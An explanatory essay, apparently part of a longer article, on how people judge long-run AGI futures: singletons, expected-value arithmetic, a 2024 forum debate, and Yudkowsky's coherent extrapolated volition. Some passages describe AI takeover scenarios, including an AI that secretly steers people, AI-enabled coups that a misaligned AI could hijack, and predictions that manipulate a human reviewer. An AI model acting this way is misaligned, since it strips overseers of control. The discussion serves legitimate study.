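# How people evaluate long-run futures with artificial general intelligence

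## What people judge when they judge a future with AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, from drafting contracts to finding faults in bridge designs. Since the early 2000s, philosophers, AI researchers and company heads have argued about what kind of world such systems might bring, often looking centuries ahead, and whether people should want it. Much of that argument concerns disasters such as human extinction, permanent tyranny, and machines that escape their makers' control. They have paid less attention to what a good outcome would look like.

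The argument uses a few terms of its own, and readers can easily get confused when a writer moves from forecasting a future to praising it.

### The vocabulary

Superintelligence is AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, such as a system that could outdo every physicist at physics and every diplomat at negotiation. Writers don't always distinguish it from AGI. Axios, in *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), used "AGI" for a "broad human or superhuman level of capability", which covers both ideas, so readers who see the word in the press should check which one the writer means.

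Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals or values its makers or users intend. If a hospital asked an AI to raise its survival rate, an aligned system would look for better treatments, while a misaligned one might turn away the sickest patients because that raises the rate faster. Alignment alone determines little about how the long-run future goes, since an aligned AI could still carry out a tyrant's goals.

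Who ends up in charge matters a great deal to these writers. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would qualify. Bostrom also counts a moral code that spreads everywhere and enforces itself, and he stresses that a singleton may contain a great variety of people pursuing their own ends. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. But if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it, because no neighbour remains to overtake it, take in its emigrants or show its subjects a better way to live.

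In a multipolar future, many powers coexist and none can overrule all the rest. For example, ten states might each have their own superintelligence and be able to hold off the other nine. Such a world may settle into an equilibrium, an arrangement that persists because no party gains by departing from it alone, as when drivers all keep to the left. An equilibrium can persist even if every party hates it. The ten states might all keep arming, for instance, because whichever disarmed first would be vulnerable.

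Lock-in occurs when a state of affairs, such as a set of values or rulers, becomes practically impossible to change. An arms race can end when somebody invents a reliable way to inspect arsenals, but a government of ageless software that could detect every plot against it might never end. Bostrom allows that surveillance and mind control could make a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, "perpetually stable".

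### Likelihood, value and influence

People who evaluate a future with AGI may be judging how likely it is, how good it would be, or whether anything people do now can change it. Someone who calls herself an optimist about AGI may mean that the outcomes she wants are probable, that the outcome everyone expects would be better than people think, or only that there is still time to influence what happens.

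Suppose Maria and Jonas both think the following future has a 70 per cent chance of happening. By 2150, AI systems run the economy and the civil service, nobody has voted for fifty years, and people live long, healthy lives on a generous public income. Maria thinks this would be splendid. Jonas thinks it would be a defeat, because people who no longer govern themselves have lost something that comfort cannot replace. Studying forecasts would not resolve their disagreement, because they already agree on how likely this future is.

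Bostrom's note on singletons is a good model of how to separate questions of likelihood, value, and influence. He thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, but he takes no position on whether that would be good, since singletons "could be good, bad, or neutral". He also allows that people could affect the outcome, because those who thought the disadvantages too great might resist and so make a singleton less likely.

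Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, attach a quantity to likelihood and another to value. ("Eutopia" is their word for a future close in value to the best that is feasible.) "Surviving" is the probability that humanity avoids a future of near-zero value this century. "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future given that it does. Since the futures that Surviving leaves out are worth almost nothing, the expected value of the whole is roughly a product:

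expected value ≈ Surviving × Flourishing

Suppose two people both put Surviving at 0.9, but one puts Flourishing at 0.95 and the other at 0.05. On a scale where the best feasible future is worth 1, removing all risk of catastrophe would add 0.095 to the expected value by the first person's estimates, and perfecting the futures in which humanity survives would add 0.045. By the second person's estimates, the gains would be 0.005 and 0.855. So although they agree about the risk, the first should work on preventing catastrophe and the second on improving the futures in which humanity survives.

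The formula separates probability from value less cleanly than it appears to, because deciding which futures are worth near zero is itself a value judgement. Some people would consider a galaxy full of contented machines and empty of people a catastrophe, while others would consider it a kind of survival. Two people can therefore expect the same events but report different probabilities of catastrophe.

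Influence is the easiest question to skip. A future may be likely and dreadful and still be a poor thing to work on if nobody can change it. In *Better Futures*, the essay series that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, the philosopher William MacAskill separately considers a problem's scale, its neglect by others and its tractability (how far effort would shift it). According to a forum digest, *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, he regards doubt about tractability as the strongest argument against his own position. This is a large concession, because someone can accept everything he writes about value and still see no way to act on it.

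On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, would loosen the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), their reason is that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. They want the rules to bind every leading developer, because a company that holds back alone falls behind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they do not say where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until somebody fills those gaps, the proposal is only weak evidence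 that powerful people have influence over the outcome, though it is good evidence that they want it.

### Three yardsticks

Calling a future good means comparing it with something, but writers on AGI do not always specify the comparison. Many compare it with the world today. By that standard, a future is good if the people in it live longer, suffer less and have more than people do now. This standard is easy to apply, but it makes almost any rich future look good.

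Others compare it with a world that never builds AGI. This requires a second forecast, because that world would also change. Its doctors would keep finding cures, and its governments might blunder into a nuclear war. Someone who expects steady progress without AGI will credit AGI only with bringing the cures sooner, while someone who expects the war may credit AGI with much more if they think it would prevent the war. Two people with identical values can therefore rate the same AGI future differently. This comparison matters most to anyone deciding whether to build AGI at all.

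The most demanding comparison is with the best feasible future. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligence, defines a best feasible outcome as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. This means that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would put the chance of anything better at one in ten thousand. Nobody is that observer, so the standard is more useful as an idea than as a way to measure actual futures.

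Forethought uses gambles to define units of value for comparing futures. Future X counts as twice as good as future Y if a guarantee of Y is exactly as good as a coin toss between X and human extinction a few centuries from now. Extinction at that point has a value of zero. Similarly, if a one-in-ten chance of X, with extinction otherwise, is as good as a guarantee of Y, then Y is worth a tenth of X.

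One possible future has no disease or paid work, and is governed by AI systems that no election or court can remove. Compared with today, it is easily acceptable, and few parents of a sick child would hesitate to choose it. Compared with a world that never builds AGI, the answer is uncertain, because that world might also conquer most diseases, though later, and keep its parliaments. Compared with the best feasible future, it falls short if some other feasible future has the same medicine and leisure and also lets people amend their laws.

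How badly such a future fails depends on what the fixed government got wrong. Suppose conscious software turns out to be possible, and the laws in force when the AIs took over let owners work it mercilessly. The future then contains an enormous wrong that nobody can put right, however content the human citizens are. How the government came to power may also matter. Forethought defines an outcome as the whole history of a society, so one could hold that no future reached through a dictator's seizure of power could be near-best, even if the dictator then rules kindly.

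The gamble also makes it hard to justify a very low score for the disease-free world. Most of its inhabitants would presumably refuse a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction in a few centuries. If they are right to refuse, their world is worth more than half as much as the best feasible future. Forethought accepts that the difficulty of reaching a near-best future is "not at all obvious", and examines the question using a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people. A low score would mean that a far better future had been within reach, not that life in the lower-scoring world was bad.

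### Why disasters are easier to agree on

Most value systems reject extinction and mass suffering, and they can do so for different reasons. A utilitarian may object to the lost happiness and a religious believer to the destruction of God's creation, but both can support the same treaty to prevent extinction. Agreeing on a positive goal is harder because it requires deciding whether a good future has ten billion people or ten trillion, whether they live in bodies or as software, and whether their lives include any hardship. Every answer to these questions favors some value systems over others.

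Forethought observes that philosophers and novelists since Plato's *Republic* have designed ideal societies that look quite dystopian now, and expects the same fate for any utopia that people design today. One response is to give up on the big picture and fix the most urgent problem, then the next. The philosopher Karl Popper called this "piecemeal engineering", and the futurist Kevin Kelly has a similar idea that he calls "protopianism". Forethought objects that superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once, and that people can't rank them without some view of the future they want. They would need such a view, for example, to decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain time for wisdom and security. Forethought would rather aim at "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society is on course for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to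 be. A reader commented beneath Forethought's essay that the "we" who are to hold this discussion can't agree on anything of significance, and that expecting a consensus is itself utopian.

Company statements tend to leave out the difficult questions. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) envisions widespread flourishing "at a level that is currently difficult to imagine", with more agency and fulfilment for individuals. This gives little guidance because hardly anyone could object to it.

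People agree less about borderline cases, even when they are judging disasters. In late 2026, AI commentators were arguing about "handover", the transfer of control over the future from people to AI systems. In *AI #197*, the newsletter writer Zvi reports that many people, like him, had declared themselves against it. He says many had also realised that strong forces would push towards a handover once superintelligence existed, and that every known alternative looked even worse in some way. "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan," he writes, and he concludes that people with no good plan even for an aligned superintelligence should not be trying to build one. His conclusion goes further than the premise, since a plan might still turn up, but he shows that rejecting an outcome is easy until somebody asks what should replace it.

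### Late 2026 and the eight cases

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. He had worked out the proof with Claude, the company's model. Two organisations for computer-checked mathematics certified it a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it, according to International Business Times's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That month, in *AI #195*, Zvi thought that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, or might not. Altman wrote in a post that NDTV Profit reprints that society will soon have to decide "how much smarter than people we are comfortable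 with AI becoming".

The first of the eight cases that follow is a 2024 forum question about whether any AGI future is both likely and good. The next two are Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for a single benevolent AI, called coherent extrapolated volition, and arguments by Joe Carlsmith and Beren Millidge about competition among many AIs. The fourth and fifth are the workshops on society after AGI and the visions of abundance by Bostrom and by Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic. The last three are the *Better Futures* essays, surveys of the futures people say they want, and career advice from 80,000 Hours and others.

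## A forum question of 2024: is any AGI future both likely and good?

In July 2024 a user of LessWrong, an online forum where people have argued about AI risk since 2009, heard a podcast guest say he hoped somebody would develop AGI in his lifetime. The user, who writes as Sherrinford, found this hope confusing and wrote *Pondering how good or bad things will be in the AGI future* about it. Sherrinford had read a lot about what could go wrong, but had never come across a concrete AGI future that seemed both likely and promising.

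### Sherrinford's reasons

Sherrinford starts by imagining a world in which AGI is impossible. Nobody ever invented large language models, and AI research stalled for good. People still die and grieve, and still run some risk of wiping themselves out. But technology and politics can keep improving, and people may perhaps meet all the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending extreme poverty and hunger. Sherrinford thinks life in the 2010s was well worth having, at least for the average person nearby, and that a world without AGI could build on it. So a future with AGI has to be better than a decent, improving world without it, not just better than the present.

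A commenter called O O thought this alternative was an illusion. O O believed that many rich countries have declined since about 2010, that the United States is an exception, and that the rest are becoming like Japan. When Sherrinford asked for sources and a causal analysis, O O posted a graph of reconstructed Roman income per head, which rises fast for some two hundred years and then slowly declines. O O suggested that people today might be like Romans of the year 26, extrapolating from growth that would not last, and added a graph for Japan. Neither graph explains what caused the declines, and Japan's income per head has fallen since 2012 only when measured in dollars, largely because the yen weakened. In constant prices it has risen slowly. O O is right, though, that steady progress without AGI is also a forecast and could be wrong.

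For the chance of human extinction or something similar, Sherrinford uses 5 per cent, the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Sherrinford thinks a drawn-out and very unpleasant catastrophe is at least as likely as one too fast for anyone to notice, and sees no reason to assume the fast kind, as some people seem to. A slow catastrophe would fill people's last years with fear and pain as well as cutting their lives short.

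Sherrinford isn't cheered by the other nineteen worlds in twenty either. To Sherrinford, descriptions of a world without suffering read like fantasy because they ignore how people find meaning, get along and feel as they spend their days. For example, a writer might say that disease has been abolished but not what former nurses now do. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a later survey of such scenarios on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that they tend to describe where humanity ends up and skip the dangerous period when AI is advancing quickly and it is unsettled who will hold power. Readers need to know about daily life to judge whether a future is good, and about the route there to judge whether it is likely.

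Sherrinford also thinks it is impossible to prepare, and sees no guarantee that everyone will share in the benefits. In Sherrinford's view, the AI companies have no clear vision of where they are heading, and journalists don't ask for one because they treat AGI as a normal way of making money. Dario Amodei partly answered this complaint a few months later by publishing a long vision. But *Mapping Positive Visions* still finds that most company leaders offer little beyond "cure cancer, solve energy", which leaves open who will govern and how people will share things that stay scarce despite abundance, such as status.

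Finally, nobody is asking the public's permission to build AGI. This objection would hold even if AGI turned out well, because people could be glad of the result and still resent that a few companies had gambled with their lives.

### Mishka's wish list

A user called mishka answered with a list of wishes for life after a "positive technological singularity", meaning AI-driven change that is too fast for anyone to foresee but turns out well. Mishka wants to explore mathematics, science and philosophy, and to learn at least as much as humanity would discover over the next few centuries without AGI. Mishka also wants to replay past experiences in high fidelity and branch off from any point in them. Other wishes are to feel what it is like to be a particular bat flying over a particular lake, and to learn why physical processes come with conscious experience. Mishka mentions immortality and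 freedom from involuntary suffering only at the end.

Much of the list grows out of things mishka already values. For instance, mishka reports a good deal of experience with altered states of consciousness and wants more of them, with finer control and a safe way to back out. Starting from the best parts of an actual life grounds the wishes in experience. It also makes them personal, so a midwife whose best hours came from being needed might find nothing on the list that appeals to her.

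Sherrinford thanked mishka but said the picture still did not feel "real", and allowed that bias or a limited imagination might be the reason. Sherrinford also repeated two questions that mishka had not answered, about how to prepare and what a typical day in 2050 will be like. The picture has other problems too. People who explored with the help of a superintelligence would depend on its goodwill. If it solved everything, they would have only solved problems left to work on, like a student who can enjoy proving a textbook theorem even though nobody needs the proof.

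The list contains part of an answer. Mishka expects to live among far stronger intelligences and hopes to form temporary hybrids with them, so that a person might for a while do work at the real frontier. Mishka would also like to help keep the singularity positive, if a middling intelligence can contribute. The hybrids would help with the worry about exercises but not with dependence, since a person could join a stronger mind only if that mind allowed it.

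### How good would AGI have to be?

Neither of them put the disagreement into numbers, but a simple illustration helps to locate it. Let B be the value of a world that never builds AGI, and G the value of a future in which AGI arrives and humanity survives. Give extinction a value of 0 and a probability of 5 per cent. Then AGI is the better bet only if

0.95 × G > B, or G > 1.053B

Now suppose that the catastrophe is slow and horrible, and worth minus 2B. The condition becomes

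0.95 × G − 0.05 × 2B > B, or G > 1.158B

Even with the horrible catastrophe, a surviving AGI future would have to be only about 16 per cent better than the world without AGI. If mishka's list is roughly right, G is well above that threshold. Sherrinford can't tell whether G is higher than B. On these assumptions, whether extinction is quick or dreadful matters much less than the value of G, which nobody can picture.

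Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gets around this by measuring the future in years of life. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the chance that launching it immediately kills everybody. The launch raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

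which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would drop to 33 per cent. Bostrom isn't claiming that a 97 per cent risk would be acceptable. In later models he lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk, and the best delay is typically a few years, unless the risk starts very high and safety improves slowly.

Bostrom also multiplies each year by a weight for its quality, but the weight makes little difference when he compares 1,400 years of life after AGI with 40 years without it. Even if a year after AGI were worth only a tenth of a year now, a launch would still be worthwhile by his formula at any risk below 71 per cent. Someone who shares Sherrinford's doubts could reply that the value of a life can't be calculated by adding up its years, or that life after AGI might be worse than no life at all, a possibility Bostrom excludes by making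 every weight positive.

Models like these tend to favour the gamble. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* expresses surprise at how easily accepting a risk of a few per cent could come out as rational for humanity, and worry that selfish people who want to save their own lives should accept even more. This gives some support to Sherrinford's complaint about permission, because the people making the decision may be willing to take more risk than the people who have to live with the result.

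The largest omission from this arithmetic is future generations. Suppose that waiting fifty years would cut the risk of extinction from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. Most people alive today would be dead or old by then, so waiting could easily leave them worse off. Someone who cares equally about the next thousand generations would still strongly favour it, since fifty years is a trivial part of the history at stake. Bostrom counts only existing people. In a note above the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned a second analysis to cover the rest, that it might never get done, and that nobody should settle the best timeline without considering other factors.

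The illustration with B and G is even cruder. It leaves out who enjoys G and who goes without, and compares only AGI with no AGI ever. B also has to include the dangers of a world without AGI. Sherrinford cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century. AI accounts for more than half of that estimated risk, but the rest would remain even if AGI were never built.

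### What someone in 1700 could have said of today

If nobody can picture a future going well, that is weak evidence about whether it will, because people fail to imagine the distant future whether it turns out well or badly. A weaver in Leeds in 1700, asked what might be good about life three centuries later, might have hoped for cheap bread, an end to smallpox, and children who outlive their parents. She would have been right about all three. But she could not have described the ordinary day of a radiographer who drives to a hospital, looks inside people's bodies and talks to her sister by telephone in the evening, and she would not have believed anyone who described it to her.

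People also tend to imagine good futures by removing whatever hurts at present. *Varieties of Doom*, another forum essay, cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that medieval peasants thought of heaven as rest because they never stopped toiling. This may be one reason Sherrinford's reading felt so thin, since a list of removed pains gives little idea of what people would do instead.

Sherrinford's request is also hard to meet because a scenario needs detail to feel real, but each added detail makes it less likely. Nobody in 1990 could have written an account of 2024 that was both detailed and probable. A scenario such as "Most people have more free time and still vote" might be likely enough to take seriously, but it is too vague for anyone to look forward to.

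The comparison with 1700 doesn't hold for work. *We Need to Recognize How Profoundly Different The AGI Future Will Be* argues that we can't infer the effects of automating every job forever from technologies that displaced only some. Its analogy is a rocket that reaches 99 per cent of orbital velocity and falls back to Earth, while a slightly more powerful one can go on to explore the solar system. The weaver's descendants lost their looms but found other work, and because employers and governments needed them, they could bargain for wages and eventually for votes. If AGI can do every job better and more cheaply, people lose that bargaining power.

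The weaver also never had to live through the whole change, which took some ten generations, whereas Sherrinford was asking about a day only 26 years away. The choice of Leeds also favors optimism. Someone on the coast of West Africa in 1700 who feared the worst from European ships would have been right for well over a century. So history is a good answer to "I can't imagine it, therefore it won't be good", but a poor reason to expect that AGI will go well. Mishka's point that a good singularity would bring possibilities nobody knows of yet has the same weakness, because there may be unknown horrors too.

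### People who expect to lose something

Some people who have thought about AGI for years grieve even over futures in which everyone survives. Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey that Sherrinford cites, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction in the coming decades at perhaps 10 to 20 per cent. In *The other side of the tidal wave* she writes that her distress goes beyond that risk, because she finds it hard to imagine life not going "off the rails" even without extinction. She expects much of what she likes about the world to be lost or badly disrupted, including writing, explaining things to people, taking pride in skills, and friendships in which people can be of use to one another. She doesn't trust that the replacements will be good, or that anyone will be able to reverse the change.

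One reader accused Grace of status quo bias, since someone could have written much the same about the industrial revolution, and most people would rather live now than in the Middle Ages. Another asked about the world she imagined. Grace replied that there were many possibilities, some good, but that it was a red flag for very powerful processes beyond your control to replace everything in your life. She thought people would be less calm about a much smaller change that felt close, such as having to move to New York City. One reply was that New York might be rather exciting, but that doesn't quite address her point about having no say in the move. A third reader expected that some communities would ban AI. Somebody replied that no country has renounced firearms, because the countries that used them conquered the ones that didn't. If that is right, people like Grace could not keep their old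 lives even if they agreed among themselves to do so.

In *Mourning a life without AI*, Jurkovic (2025) describes looking at his only pair of winter boots and thinking that he would probably never buy another. He believes advanced AI will more likely than not kill everyone within twenty years. He also sees some chance of a utopia in which people live for billions of years, so he calculates that his life will be far better in expectation than it would have been without recent AI progress. But he admits he would be very scared to press a button with a 60 per cent chance of killing him and a 15 per cent chance of taking him to that utopia. He had hoped to raise a family in a world like this one, and a simulated family would not be the same to him, because the children would either have no inner life or be real people he had put into a worse world than the one outside the simulation.

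Jurkovic's case complicates the sum with B and G. He gives G an astronomical value, so the sum overwhelmingly favours AGI, but he still mourns. Someone who emigrates to a richer country can, without confusion, be sure of having chosen well and still miss their village. Jurkovic can likewise accept the sum and still mourn, though his fear may be only an instinct that he should overrule.

In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström rejects Bostrom's argument and calls the case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he is older than most of the people now alive whose lives Bostrom hopes to extend, so he has less time to wait for a cure for ageing and might seem to have more to gain from haste. But he worries that an AI apocalypse may kill him before he reaches 65.

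## Coherent extrapolated volition: one benevolent AI in control

If no rival can safely hold back alone, a single power could make them all follow the same rules. Some writers have proposed that a superintelligence should be that power, provided someone can make it benevolent.

### The case for a single controller

Besides arms races, Bostrom lists some less familiar problems that a singleton could solve. Independent powers might race to colonise space, each wasting resources to stay ahead of the others. A model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts this waste unless a singleton prevents it. Competition might also favour software minds that never rest or play. If they can outwork the minds that do, they will win the resources to copy themselves, and eventually no other kind may remain. A singleton could change the rules so that such minds gained no advantage.

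In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) worried about careless AI builders. He thought each was unlikely to succeed, but there were many of them, and cheaper computing power made the job easier every year. He expected most of those who did succeed to kill everyone by accident. He thought a benevolent AI could stop the other builders if it arrived first.

Bostrom imagines that such a controller could be unlike a government, a superintelligence that people hardly notice in daily life and that guarantees security but does little else. It might deliberately keep many different societies going so that a failing one could learn from its neighbours. This partly answers the worry that a singleton has no rivals to correct it, though the societies would survive only as long as the singleton allowed it. Bostrom also warns that creating a singleton by force, while its opponents still had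 significant power, could be harmful and dangerous.

### From Fred's diamond to humanity's wishes

Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), wanted a goal for the AI that didn't depend on its programmers being wise. He argued against giving it just a few moral principles, because human psychology contains hundreds of drives and an AI would disregard whatever the list left out. An AI told only to keep people safe, for instance, might lock everybody indoors. He proposed that the AI instead work out what people would want if they were wiser and better informed, and act where those wishes agree. He called this humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV.

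He explains "volition" with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would respect his decision but frustrate his volition, because he would have asked for box B if he had known. Extrapolating Fred's volition only requires correcting one belief. For CEV, the AI would have to model everyone alive and make much larger changes.

Under coherent extrapolated volition, a benevolent AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, had thought for longer, and were more like the people they wish they were. For example, Fred might decide to murder Steve and claim to be protecting others, when really he just hates Steve. If Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and a calmer Fred would be horrified by the plan, then the murder is not part of his volition. The AI would also model people growing wiser together, since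 they influence one another and sometimes make one another kinder.

Yudkowsky uses three terms to describe how unreliable an extrapolation is. "Spread" is high when a person might develop in several ways that lead to different wishes. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if they had one and complain if they didn't. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. They might agree at once, agree only after years of education, or find the wish incomprehensible.

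Wishes cohere when many people's volitions strongly agree, have little spread or muddle, and face no strong disagreement. This differs from a majority vote. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, clear preference among 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one among 60 per cent.

The AI would need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. Suppose our very distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks the AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Predictions about such distant selves are unreliable, so he would use them as warnings long before using them as instructions.

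CEV is also only a first step, or "initial dynamic". The AI would work out what sort of AI, constitution or other arrangement humanity would want, and then replace itself with that. On the SL4 mailing list in June 2004, Yudkowsky wrote that the collective volition might even choose something other than a benevolent AI. He himself hoped for emergency help and a small set of background rules that would work like laws of nature. (Ageing is such a rule today, and he would like to end it.) People would otherwise run their own lives, and direct votes would gradually take over as their decisions became wiser. But he left these hopes out of the initial design, because humanity might want something else.

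Before the AI's final launch, a "Last Judge" might review its predicted outcome. The Judge would be a tolerant, broad-minded person who could answer yes or no but couldn't ask for changes. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that the finished theory would require a Judge, but he insisted that programmers may keep an off switch until the final launch and may not steer the AI.

### A world of three people

Suppose humanity consists of Ruth, a nurse in Cork; Dinesh, a chess teacher in Pune; and Marit, who herds reindeer in northern Norway and slaughters them for meat.

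Dinesh distrusts doctors, and Marit thinks people should leave illness to nature. But Dinesh would want medicines if he understood how they work, and Marit would change her mind after thinking about the children who die. All three volitions therefore strongly favour ending disease, so the AI ends it, even though two of the three people would have voted against this beforehand. It therefore matters a great deal whether the AI has understood Dinesh and Marit correctly.

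Ruth and Dinesh disagree about abolishing all struggle. Ruth would welcome it, while Dinesh thinks that winning means nothing to a player who cannot lose. Marit could end up on either side, depending on experiences she hasn't had yet. Because their wishes don't cohere, the AI leaves the decision to them. It could do more if they would all accept a compromise, such as letting Ruth live without struggle while Dinesh keeps his tournaments. Without a compromise, struggle continues for now, so waiting favors Dinesh over Ruth.

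Ruth and Dinesh would also ban the slaughter of reindeer, which is how Marit lives. If they feel only a vague distaste, and Ruth still eats lamb on Sundays, Marit's strong and settled wish to continue could outweigh both of theirs. If Marit herself would give up the slaughter once she understood what a reindeer feels, all three agree and the ban goes ahead. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, suggests that a small minority who care strongly about animals should be able to protect them, because most people would gain little from hurting animals after superintelligence. Marit is an exception, because a ban would end her way of life.

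The hard case is when all three would still feel strongly after any amount of reflection. The rule that prevention needs less agreement doesn't settle it, because Ruth and Dinesh can invoke the rule to prevent slaughter and Marit can invoke it to prevent a ban. The initial design also gives Marit no rights. Yudkowsky guesses that humanity would add a bill of rights, but he refuses to write one himself because he would expect to get at least three rights out of ten wrong.

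Yudkowsky reconsidered even the easier answers within two days of writing the essay. He decided that his rules about coherence and influence described a pleasant world that people might choose, but did not necessarily belong in the AI's initial design. He feared that an AI that had to compromise on everything could never make the large improvements its programmers had missed.

### Dictators, protectors and servants

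Other people have imagined benevolent control that doesn't depend on extrapolating anyone's wishes. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the twelve futures in the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, several of which have a single AI in charge.

In one future, an AI "benevolent dictator" openly runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is good. People run their own lives within the rules. They can see which rule is hurting them and complain about it, but only the AI can change it. The minority who dislike the arrangement have no other government to turn to.

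A "protector god" AI hides so well that many people doubt it exists. It makes people as happy as it can while preserving their feeling that they control their own destiny. A chemist might spend ten years on a vaccine and never learn that the AI arranged her lucky result. She would feel freer than under the open dictator, but she would have even less chance of getting a mistake corrected, because she couldn't petition a ruler she didn't know about.

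The "gatekeeper" is closer to Bostrom's nearly invisible enforcer. It prevents anyone from building another superintelligence and otherwise interferes as little as it can. People would run almost everything themselves, but technological progress would stall for good. If they later discovered a safe way to build a superintelligence that could cure their diseases, the gatekeeper would still stop them.

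Tegmark's "enslaved god" obeys the people who confine it. They can correct its mistakes, an advantage over the other arrangements, but nobody else can correct their mistakes. *AI-enabled coups*, from 2025, warns that a small group could use AI to seize power. Anyone seizing power today needs soldiers, police and clerks, who may refuse to help. AI systems that could do those jobs and always obeyed would remove this obstacle, so better alignment could make a dictatorship easier to establish.

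A commenter on that work adds that the plotters might lose control too, because they would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use people to monitor it. That would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself. One safeguard would be to divide control, so that the AI took major actions only when, say, a company, a court and a parliament all agreed. This would make a coup harder, but the three bodies would then have to settle the kind of disagreement that CEV is supposed to resolve.

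In principle, CEV avoids rule by the AI's owners, because the programmers' wishes count no more than anyone else's. It also involves looking for what people would later regret and correcting it early. But after launch the AI makes those corrections, and people can influence it only through its predictions of what they would want.

The best-known fictional version is the Culture, the setting of a series of novels by Iain M. Banks. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) describes it as a civilisation formed from seven or eight humanoid species. AIs called Minds, vastly more intelligent than people, govern the worlds where its citizens live. *Fully Automated Luxury Gay Space Communism*, a scholarly article on the series, describes a society without scarcity that seeks to maximise personal freedom, though its political structure is somewhat unclear. When an interviewer asked Banks whether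 gods would really be like the Minds, he replied, "If we're lucky" (quoted in Jacobs, 2009).

The Culture has many Minds, so one can correct another's mistake, but it is less obvious that people can correct a Mind's. Fetlińska's *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* cites the critic David Pattie's remark that the humans in the novel *Excession* are subsidiary to a plot that the Minds play out over their heads. *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* (2025) goes further and argues that the Culture treats people more like pets than independent agents, since they have every luxury and no real influence. As evidence, it observes that anything interesting in the novels happens outside the Culture, but the reason may only be that stories about contented people tend to be dull.

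The complaint about influence is better founded. The citizens of the Culture could not remove the Minds if the Minds refused to go, whereas fifty million voters can remove a government that has failed them. The citizens therefore lack a power that voters have together, even though a single voter among fifty million has hardly any influence.

### Checking the answer

Fred can open the box to check whether it holds a diamond, but nobody can check an AI's prediction of what he would want after a century of reflection, because he hasn't done that reflecting. The AI might be wrong about him, or it might find a plausible argument that he would want what it already intended to do.

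Yudkowsky wanted the system to fail visibly. If people's extrapolated wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI should suspend itself or call a programmer instead of guessing. This helps when the AI knows it is uncertain, but it would not catch errors the AI was confident about.

The Last Judge is meant to catch some of those errors, but the job may be impossible to do well. Yudkowsky asks how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to America in 2000. Abolitionists might have been glad that slavery had ended, but most of them would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He expects even a very good future to contain something that horrifies people today. The Judge therefore can't veto every horrifying future without rejecting good ones, but tolerating horror may let a terrible future through. Arbital adds that the prediction could contain material that damages or manipulates the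 Judge's mind.

Programmers could respond to a veto by changing the design and trying again, but each attempt gives them more influence over the result. Choosing among *n* outcomes exerts log₂ *n* bits of influence. Yudkowsky would allow three tries, or about 1.6 bits, and thought that anyone who went through sixteen (4 bits) should rethink the whole strategy. Arbital adds that after a dozen attempts, the version that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden, rather than one without flaws.

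Arbital concludes that CEV is far too difficult a goal for anyone's first superintelligence. It recommends starting with an AI that performs a limited task to get the world out of immediate danger, and considering CEV for the second. This is sensible, but it means that something other than CEV would have to hold off careless rivals in the meantime.

### If reflection doesn't bring people together

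LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the proposal: it would be difficult to build, and human values may not converge. Yudkowsky gives several reasons for hope. Some disagreements come from factual mistakes, which knowledge would remove. Hatreds also tend to cancel out because each side wants the other to lose, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up.

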